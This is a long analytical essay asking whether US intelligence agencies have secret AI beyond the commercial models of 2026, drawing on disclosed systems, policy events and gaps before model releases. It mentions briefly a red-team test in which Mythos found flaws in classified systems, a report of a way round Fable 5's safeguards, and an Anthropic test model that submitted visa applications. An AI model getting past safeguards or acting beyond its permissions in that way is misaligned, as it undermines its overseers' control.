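In 2024 the most widely used tool the US intelligence agencies had disclosed was Osiris, a CIA system for summarising and asking questions about unclassified information. Thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies used it, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). The CIA built Osiris with language models from several companies. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, wouldn't name them. The agency was trying all the major models without committing to any, partly because they kept overtaking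 one another.

The CIA had also reportedly spent two years on a chatbot for its analysts, which Nover describes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*. Such a tool depends on both what the agency knows about foreign leaders and the quality of the model.

Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against illegal fentanyl sales, is the source of the headline about using generative AI three years before ChatGPT, which sounds like evidence of a secret lead. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, searched internet and dark-web data and used generative AI to write summaries of the evidence. It found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had found on their own.

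The agencies were early customers for a technology that researchers were developing in public years before ChatGPT. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-2, which could already write fluent, if unreliable, text, in 2019. Rhombus also says it predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty, which is impressive but hard to judge without a list of its other forecasts.

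In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, asked outside suppliers to propose a new kind of model that could answer spoken or written questions about its images. Companies weren't meeting this specialised need. The agency's director of innovation, Mark Munsell, complained that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography".

### How a company model runs on a classified network

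Public chatbots run on internet-connected servers, so analysts can't paste secret documents into them. For classified work, an approved cloud provider runs a copy of the AI model on secure servers. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon, according to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Palantir supplied the secure software and Amazon supplied the cloud.

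The model still needs access to the agency's secrets, but training it on them would be risky because it might later repeat them to someone without the right clearance. Agencies can instead use retrieval, which lets the model look up documents without permanently learning them.

Before an analyst can ask a question such as how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, software has to convert the agency's reports into searchable passages. It turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. When the analyst asks the question, the system converts it into numbers in the same way and looks for the closest matches, but only in the library that the analyst has permission to use. It then sends those passages to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Many systems delete the exchange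 when the session ends, and the numbers inside the model never change.

An Iraq analyst who asked the same assistant about spies in China would get nothing secret, because the relevant reports aren't in that analyst's library. This preserves the need-to-know rule, although a mistake in permissions could still expose a document.

Retrieval also affects how much weight to give an insider's testimony. Someone who watched a classified chatbot give precise answers about secret ship movements might honestly report that it was far beyond anything the public had, even though its general ability could be the same as the public version's and only the documents different. A witness would be more informative if they could describe the system doing a task that needed no secret facts, such as a hard mathematical proof, before any company's model could.

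Security checks can mean that users on classified networks get AI models later than the public does. Microsoft offered GPT-4 for top-secret networks in May 2024, nearly 14 months after OpenAI released it, and Bajak noted that it still needed accreditation for classified work. The length of the delay varies, and in 2026 the government tested Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on classified systems.

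The Pentagon's largest chatbot service, GenAI.mil, handles only unclassified work. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. More than a million people signed on. Ask Sage, a private platform that connects government users to company models, had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 agencies. They paid for software that made commercial models safe to use with their own files.

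### Comparison with public technology of the same date

| System and date | Builder and model | Task | Data | Public technology at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient prototypes, 2016 | NRO; models undisclosed | Spotting unusual activity and aiming satellites | Spy-satellite images and signals | Image recognition; a similar BlackSky service by 2019 |
| Project Maven, 2017 | Pentagon, with Google's help | Labelling objects in video | Drone footage | Google's open-source machine-learning tools |
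| Sable Spear, 2019 | Rhombus Power | Tracing fentanyl sellers and summarising evidence | Internet and dark-web data | GPT-2 |
| Osiris, by 2024 | CIA, with several companies' models | Summaries and questions | Open sources | The companies' own chatbots |
| GenAI.mil, 2025 | Pentagon, with Gemini, then ChatGPT and Grok | Drafting and analysing files | Unclassified work | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |

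None of these systems could do a wider range of mental work than the best public technology of its time. Sentient and the early Maven each did one kind of job. The later tools have a broader range because they contain models built by companies, and that range grew as the models improved.

The agencies' main advantage is in data and sensors. In 2019, BlackSky used 25 satellites, more than 40,000 news sources and data from 100 million mobile devices, but it had no access to the NRO's best cameras or to intercepted communications. The NRO paper on Sentient's challenges mentions a catalogue, built up over decades, of some 750,000 places and objects that analysts could report on. Even with better software, a company couldn't match a system that can get spy satellite images on demand.

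It is therefore reasonable to think that agencies lead in some narrow tasks but depend on companies for general models. The dependence is better supported, because whenever agencies have disclosed who supplied the language model in a general-purpose tool, the supplier has been a company. Outsiders can't measure any lead in narrow tasks, because the agencies publish no accuracy figures for Sentient and little that would allow a fair comparison with BlackSky. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank, told Bajak that the military has repeatedly promoted "miracle weapons" that later fell short, so agencies may have exaggerated their narrow systems too.

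This division could change. German mentions a report that the Pentagon had discussed training language models on secret data. A model trained this way might be better than any public model at military analysis, even if a company built it and its general reasoning was no better.

### What the disclosed systems leave out

Agencies choose what to disclose, so the known programmes may not be typical. Bajak wrote that most of the agencies' experiments with generative AI were happening in secret, and Mulchandani wouldn't say whether the CIA was using it for anything major on classified networks. In the Sentient case, the NRO completely withheld at least 24 pages of its 2021 presentations.

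Declassification is also slow. Most of the Sentient papers made public in 2019 were several years old, and no comparable papers about language models have appeared yet. Current knowledge of those models comes largely from interviews, contractors and court cases, which might not reveal a programme known to only a few hundred people.

Officials' public enthusiasm for AI also doesn't show whether they have a secret model. In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, Scolese (May 2026) called AI one of the most rapidly maturing technologies most people had ever seen. An agency head would say that whether the agency had no secret model or wanted to hide one.

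The record is still some evidence against an independent secret system, because a government with its own superior model would eventually want many analysts to use it. A reasonable guess is that the agencies would look this dependent on companies about two-thirds as often if such a system existed as if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of two to three. For a system that thousands of analysts already use, one to five is more appropriate, since those analysts would have little reason to use Osiris or pay for Ask Sage.

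## How governments reacted to company models in 2026

The events of 2026 test whether the government had better AI than companies did. That year, companies built models good enough at hacking to alarm officials, who had to respond quickly and partly in public. Agencies' purchases of company chatbots are a weaker test, since low prices and convenience alone might explain them.

If the US government already had an AI years ahead of those models, its officials should have known beforehand how dangerous AI could be to computer networks. They should also have used their system to find and repair the flaws in their own networks. They would have had little need for company models, except to see how fast the companies were catching up. If officials instead seemed surprised by the danger, vulnerable to it and dependent on company models, an independent secret system becomes less likely.

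Some reactions, such as an export ban, provide little evidence about whether a government secretly has a better model. It would want to keep a powerful hacking tool away from foreign states either way.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first conflict was over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", even in the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against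 Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Anthropic sued in March. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties" on the company mainly for criticising government views. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national ..." (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

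As far as outsiders can see, the Pentagon replaced Claude, one of the world's best models, with a model from OpenAI. A believer in secret government AI could argue that it dropped Claude because it had something better. But the court assumed that Claude was doing work the Pentagon cared about, and if the Pentagon had owned a far better system, it could have moved that work there and quietly let the contract lapse. Its leaders chose a public punishment instead, although they could have done so out of anger or for political reasons whether or not they had a better system.

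### The June order and memorandum

Anthropic began working with officials on a response to the new models around late April, the month Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. On 2 June Trump signed the resulting executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Pentagon and the committee that oversees national security systems 30 days to make the cyber defence of their networks a priority. An agency that had owned a superior hacking AI for years would have had reason to make this a priority much earlier, though the order's language may be routine.

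The order also set up voluntary vetting, and Trump ruled out any compulsory licence. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced cyber capabilities. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using classified tests that officials had 60 days to develop.

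A few days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Trump instructed them to bring in the best models from several vendors quickly, "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. The remedy was to buy faster, so the national security workforce must have been behind the public. Trump also wanted contracts to ensure that no company could disable or alter an AI system the military depended on, a concern that comes with buying AI from companies.

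The memorandum is some evidence that the government might later build its own AI, but weaker evidence that it had already done so. It allows agencies to build their own AI where commercial products don't suit their security needs or missions. Trump also asked for a plan that should include high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and promised a classified annex within 90 days. The annex could contain almost anything, but a plan to give agencies adequate computing power suggests that some of them lacked it in June 2026.

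### What Mythos found in classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a later, milder account from an unnamed US official. Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. The model identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government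 test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a red-team exercise, not a breach by outsiders. In a red-team exercise, an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weak points.

The two accounts differ a great deal. Finding a flaw doesn't mean an attacker can break in, because the attacker may be unable to reach it or may run into other defences behind it. The official also didn't repeat Warner's "almost all". Warner was passing on somebody else's remark, the official had a motive to play down an embarrassment, and the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The official's version is safer to rely on because it is more specific and claims less. Even by that account, a company's model quickly found weaknesses in some of the government's most secure systems.

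This is probably the best evidence from 2026 against an independent secret system, because an agency with a superior hacking AI would have had strong reason to check classified networks first. But there are other possible explanations. Large organisations often know about flaws for months before fixing them, and a new tester nearly always finds something. An agency might also avoid using a secret tool on its own networks because the staff who maintain them would then learn about it. Still, Rudd runs the agency most likely to have such a tool, and the results alarmed him, if Warner described his reaction accurately.

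### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected cyber defenders. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using them, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

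The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested other models and found that even weaker ones already on sale could find the same software flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time.

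The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The ban itself is weak evidence about a secret system. The reason for it, a warning from a company's researchers, is more informative. If Anthropic's account is right, officials also acted without establishing that weaker public models could do the same thing, which they could have checked without any secret AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the concern look trivial, but Finley reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at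 these tasks". The Commerce Department seems to have known less about frontier models than the companies did, but a secret team elsewhere in the government might have known much more.

### Government-approved customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI ran into similar trouble two weeks after Anthropic. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but offered it to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but hadn't expected to need officials' approval for each customer.

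Accounts differ slightly on how formal this approval was. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write that the government had to approve customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and didn't want this to become the default.

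The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then examined the model further, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission to launch. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official's statement was correct under the June order, but OpenAI had just limited a product launch at officials' request.

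Officials improvised, dealing with each model as it arrived, because they had announced a vetting process in early June and didn't have to finish it until August. If the government had already had stronger AI for years, it would have had time to prepare rules, though it might have withheld them to avoid explaining why it needed them.

### "Digital nuclear weapons"

On 30 June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an Amazon Web Services conference that one could fairly describe the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was almost certainly talking about companies' models, because the phrase comes from a passage about "these frontier AI models", which he had been discussing with the president's advisers (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). Quoted alone, it sounds like a hint about a secret weapon. The comparison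 is also misleading because companies own these models, whereas the American government owned the first nuclear weapons.

Much of the speech was an appeal to suppliers. Ratcliffe admitted that the CIA had often taken three years or more to buy a new technology and check its security, by which time the technology was out of date. The agency now aimed to complete most purchases within six months. A director has reason to exaggerate how slow things were before he arrived, but an agency with a long lead in AI would be less worried about falling behind its suppliers. Ratcliffe also boasted of a "technology-enabled search" for an American airman shot down in Iran. He said only the CIA could have carried it out, which would fit a lead in narrow tools.

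### The secret tests and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government has kept its framework for evaluating company models secret. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested records about it and sued to get them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the 132 pages the group received in September. Officials had redacted nearly everything, leaving little more than the names of two White House technology officials involved. Marcus joked that conspiracy theorists might wonder what the government was hiding.

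The most mundane explanation for the redactions is that they hide how the tests work and what officials said about them. If developers could see a test of hacking ability in advance, they could train their models to pass it, and publishing the questions might also reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The redactions are therefore almost no evidence of a secret system. But because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials are holding back a dangerous model or punishing a company they dislike.

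The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a committee that coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. National intelligence director Jay Clayton leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The committee's name doesn't show that the government has a superintelligence to operate, because Trump had been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

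Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, its members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

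Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he should be among the first to know if one of them had a superior AI. Yet the Force he leads is asking scientists to explain the risks and companies to provide early warnings.

### Did officials not know, or were they pretending?

Officials' surprise at the company models is very weak evidence against a secret government system, because they may not have known about one, just as Truman didn't know about the atomic bomb while he was vice president. The Commerce Department officials behind the June directive, for example, would have had no need to know about a classified programme at the Pentagon.

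This explanation is less convincing for senior officials. Trump signed the memorandum about the capability gap, Ratcliffe runs the CIA, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Rudd reportedly told Warner about the Mythos test. A programme unknown to all four would have to be outside the CIA and the NSA, or its managers would have to be deceiving their superiors. It would also be of little use in protecting networks, planning operations or advising the president, so it could be a small, isolated laboratory but not a system that agencies rely on.

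Alternatively, the officials may have known and acted like ordinary customers to hide their lead. In the Second World War, the Allies hid their codebreaking by sometimes sending a reconnaissance plane over ships they had already located from decoded messages, so that the enemy would blame the plane. If an agency with its own AI stopped buying company models, suppliers and foreign spies might ask what had replaced them. Purchases alone are therefore weak evidence that a government depends on company models.

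A government could buy licences for company models just to look like a normal customer, since they cost little compared with an intelligence budget. Other events are harder to explain as pretence. Leaving flaws in classified systems for Mythos to find would be reckless, because foreign spies could find them too. A government also didn't need a court battle with Anthropic, or a two-week shutdown of a popular product, to keep up the appearance.

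People who believe in the pretence should also say in advance what conduct would count against it. If the agencies had ignored Mythos, and Mythos had found no flaws in their classified systems, believers would reasonably have taken this as evidence that the government had something better. The opposite happened, so it must make a better government system at least somewhat less likely. How much less likely depends mainly on the Mythos test and the June memorandum, which are hard to explain as either ignorance or pretence.

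### Privileged access and how it could create a lasting gap

The same events are strong evidence for privileged access, whatever officials' motives were. Intelligence agencies tested Mythos on classified systems, and federal agencies were among the organisations that could use Mythos 5 from 26 June. Until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, approved organisations in the United States could use Anthropic's most capable model while the public couldn't use even the restricted version. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners expanded early access to important models and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

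| Model | Early or special access | Public release | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 40 organisations, and reportedly the NSA, by April | None in that form | About two months before Fable 5; longer for hacking |
| Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders on 9 June; about 100 companies and agencies from 26 June | Only as Fable 5, with stronger safeguards | None for most work at launch; no end date for hacking |
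| GPT-5.6 | Government previews from late May; about 20 companies from 26 June | 9 July | About six weeks for the government, 13 days for the companies |
| Future "covered" models | The government, for up to 30 days before trusted partners | The company decides | Up to 30 days, plus however long only trusted partners have access |

If the government gets every new model 30 days before everyone else, its lead stays at 30 days. The lead grows if companies delay public releases while still supplying the government with new models. The White House order limits the government's own early-access period but not how long a model may stay with trusted partners. Companies formally decide when to release a model more widely, but officials can ask them to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6.

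Safeguards could permanently leave the public with weaker hacking tools than approved users have. The public gets Fable 5, which blocks hacking tasks that Mythos 5 will carry out, even though both use the same underlying model. This gap will persist if Anthropic splits every future model in the same way. An agency could also get more from the same model as the public by spending more on each question. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 with settings that let it reason for longer or divide a task among several agents, and a government could afford to use these far more heavily than most customers. The White House memorandum also allows agencies to customise commercial models, so they could end up with versions nobody else has.

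A lasting lead in general ability would be much harder to arrange. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much output, and the public could use Sol two weeks later. To stay far ahead overall, officials would have to hold back every leading American company for many months at a time, while customers and investors demanded the new models. They also can't control foreign developers. China's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 when Anthropic checked the Amazon report.

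## How far unreleased company models run ahead of the public

Privileged access gives a government only what the companies have built, so any lead it provides depends on how good the companies' unreleased models are. Nobody doubts that such models exist. In autumn 2026 they solved several famous problems in mathematics and computer science, and the companies themselves announced the results. It is less clear how long the release gap is (the time between a company first having a capability and making it publicly available), and whether companies hold back finished capabilities to release them on a schedule.

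### Measuring the gap

Readers can measure the gap by counting the months between the date of a result that a company credits to an unreleased model and the date a comparable model became public.

Both dates can mislead. Companies announce results some time after their models produce them, so counting from the announcement makes the gap look too short. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) credits "an internal research Claude model". Both companies announced the result on 26 October, but *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery to 16 October. A ten-day delay hardly matters, but a model may exist for months before it does anything worth announcing.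 The second date can be too late, because a public model may have been able to do the same thing before anyone asked it to.

Some gaps are also still open, and averaging only the closed ones would leave out any model a company is still holding back, making companies look quicker to release than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of models that anyone can download, separates the question of when followers will match today's leader, which nobody can answer yet, from the question of how long ago the leader was at the followers' current level, which can be answered now.

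### The cases

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026), published on 5 October, contains a proof that started as the work of an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the textbook method takes about n² steps, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. The proof also cuts the time for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network from n³ to n^2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM saving is about 1% at best, but computer scientists had built a large body of theory on the assumption that no such saving was possible.

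Williams then tested whether public models could have found the proof. In 2023 a student had written notes on an approach that the student had tried with Williams, without success. Given those notes and two older papers, the public model Fable 5.1 completed the first step in 20 minutes and the second in about half an hour. Opus 5.5, another public Claude model, was a little slower. The rest of the proof followed from known results. Without the notes, neither model completed the first step in three attempts.

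There was no gap for this proof if the user had the right notes, but without them the gap was still open in mid-October. Three attempts are not many, and the internal model may have made thousands. By 11 November, Anthropic was selling a stronger public model, Fable 5.2. If that model can find the proof unaided, the gap was about five weeks from publication, but this is now hard to test fairly because the proof is online.

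The most recent case is from Google DeepMind. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes two number-theory papers that the company posted on 2 December. They prove one of a set of predictions from the 1980s about number systems in which whole numbers can break down into primes in more than one way. An internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. 新智元 calls the model a "hidden version" of Gemini 4 in the headline of *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), which makes it sound like a secret even though Google had openly credited it.

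The public already had a model closely related to that one, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) dates from October. DeepMind also ran its internal version inside Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents. Some of the internal version's advantage may have come from the agents and the computing time they used, and outsiders can't tell how much.

Public models produce famous results too. In July 2026, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 had been publicly available since 1 July.

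| Case | First dated evidence | Comparable public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes training, August 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Olympiad gold medal | OpenAI and Google announce it, July 2025 | An open-weight model from China's DeepSeek, November 2025 | About 4 months at most from the announcement |
| Mythos | Anthropic's staff start using it, 24 February 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months; still open for hacking |
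| Jacobian conjecture | July 2026 | Fable 5, already public | None |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Paper of 5 October 2026 | Perhaps Fable 5.2, by 11 November | About 5 weeks or more; none with the right notes |
| Number theory | Papers of 2 December 2026 | None yet | Open |

Within two weeks, Google put on sale a faster, weaker version of the olympiad model that won gold. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* tested that version. The Mythos date comes from AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, which counted Mythos as still unreleased after four months because the government had by then forced Fable 5 offline.

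The AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months came from its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He was counting the time until a company *announces* a capability, which can be well before release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, for example, and released it in April 2025. The gap to release should therefore be at least as long as his figure, but most of the gaps in the table are at the bottom of his range or below it.

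The main reason is probably that most cases start from an announcement, which leaves out the period he was trying to estimate. Only GPT-4 and Mythos have a known starting date inside the company, and their gaps of 7 and 3.5 months both fall within his range. His estimate has held up reasonably well, although two cases are not much of a test.

### What a few months are worth

A gap of four months matters more when models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, which can be used to convert a gap in months into a rough difference in capability. No model has been tested on every benchmark, so the method jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, much as exam boards compare pupils who sat different exams.

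Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that rate, it rises about 7 points in six months, and 3.5 to 10.5 points over Kokotajlo's three to nine months. Epoch AI describes a gap of around 7 points as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5. Users noticed that improvement, but GPT-5 was still recognisably the same sort of product as o3.

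Converting points to months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months. The most likely explanations are that the best score rises in jumps and has been rising faster lately. Small differences in score can also be measurement error, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new statistical method partly to better estimate that uncertainty.

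A more direct measurement exists for one company, Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, that relies heavily on private benchmarks. The evaluation group METR published a chart of AECI scores for the company's public and internal models. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses this chart to calculate the gap between them for each day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 counting the weeks when Fable 5 was offline.

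If an AECI point is worth about as much as an ECI point, which is uncertain, 5 points is a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year, or about two months if Anthropic was improving twice as fast. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so a small team may have had it earlier. The chart also compares internal models only with Anthropic's own public models. When OpenAI or Google has a better public model, the gap between Anthropic's internal models and the best model available to the public is smaller.

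### Why companies hold models back

Safety testing is the reason companies give most often for delaying a release. A public model needs filters and monitors that can withstand millions of users, some of them trying to build weapons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who warned that AI's power was quickly outgrowing people's control over it. Government requests have also caused delays.

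Releasing a model also takes a lot of routine work. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal and publicity work, and extra training in skills that customers want but researchers don't need, such as designing PowerPoint slides. A very large model can be too expensive to serve to the public until the company has made a cheaper version. A company also has security and competitive reasons to wait, because rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers.

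The company can meanwhile use the model itself. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, said that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that the model raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. A company that gains this much from private use has a reason to prolong it. But an unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and a competitor may release something better first.

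### Do companies release finished abilities on a schedule?

Some people go further and say that the companies finished today's AI long ago and are releasing it in steps. This has some basis in fact, because OpenAI openly practises what it calls iterative deployment. In February 2023 Sam Altman argued for releasing successively stronger systems so that people and institutions would have time to adapt and make rules. Budwell's claim that somebody is preparing humanity for the news sounds much like this argument.

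OpenAI also once held back a finished model and released it in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions because it was worried about fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (values set during training), in November. By August, two recent graduates had already made their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing time. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

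OpenAI once released a finished model in planned stages for society's benefit, but it announced the full model on the first day, with samples of its writing, and the whole process took nine months. Iterative deployment is also meant to prevent a stockpile of unreleased advances. Under this policy, a company releases imperfect systems early and often so that the public never faces a sudden jump. A company that hid years of progress would be breaking the policy.

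Competition would make a longer schedule hard to keep. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies compete for the same customers and staff, and any of them could attract many more by releasing its best abilities early. Suppose five companies shared a secret schedule, and each independently had a 95% chance of keeping to it in any quarter. Over three years they would make 60 such decisions, and the chance that all five kept to the schedule throughout would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If each had a 99% chance per quarter, the result would be about 55%, so the schedule would require extreme discipline. The American government might enforce that at home, but it can't make Chinese companies comply.

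The companies' behaviour looks more like a race than a coordinated schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, although Anthropic's method beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. A company that fears losing credit to a competitor would publish as soon as it heard that the competitor was about to, so the shared date doesn't prove coordination.

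The speed at which open-weight models catch up with closed ones is weaker evidence against a long hidden lead than it first appears. SemiAnalysis found that each generation of open-weight models has taken half as long as the last to catch up with the first closed model of its era. If other developers can reproduce an ability within months, it seems unlikely that the leading companies had been hiding it for years. But those developers learn partly from the leading companies' public models, so if the leading companies were withholding abilities, the open-weight models would be held back too.

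Open-weight models limit how long a leading company can profitably delay a release. If a company with a four-month lead releases nothing for much longer than that, customers can get an equally good open-weight model for little more than the cost of running it. Companies can wait longer when the capability is hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months.

The companies' spending also doesn't fit the idea that they release finished models on a schedule. OpenAI would be unlikely to devote half of its computing power to research if its next several models were already finished. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the industry's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and models have improved as the chips arrived. Companies also release models that fail. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed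 users so badly in April 2025 that the company rebuilt its AI team. If Meta had held better models in reserve, it could have released one of those instead.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's internal models, which METR found improving quickly over the same months as its public ones. If the company had finished its models years ago, its internal scores would have started high and stayed flat while its public scores slowly caught up. Anthropic has also disclosed some of the models it was holding back. According to AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests*, the company's 2026 risk report included an internal "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of research tasks, beating Mythos 5.

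METR saw only one company, Anthropic, and had limited access there. Still, secretly delaying releases by more than a year would require rivals to cooperate and Anthropic to have shown METR misleading data. The evidence is perhaps a tenth as likely if such a delay exists as if it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of one to ten). A delay of a few months fits the evidence, and companies do time product launches around conferences and competitors.

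### Why a smooth trend can't settle it

People who believe AI releases follow a schedule often point to how smooth progress looks on a chart. Planned releases and ordinary research would probably both produce a smooth line. In ordinary research, thousands of people make small improvements, chips arrive at a fairly steady rate, and an index that averages dozens of benchmarks hides jumps in individual scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd counted 37 benchmarks in the ECI and noted outside estimates that put even Mythos, which alarmed governments, roughly on the existing trend.

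The number of transistors on a chip also grew smoothly for decades. Chip makers coordinated through a published roadmap, but it set targets for things nobody yet knew how to make. Smooth growth is about equally likely with or without a hidden stockpile, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

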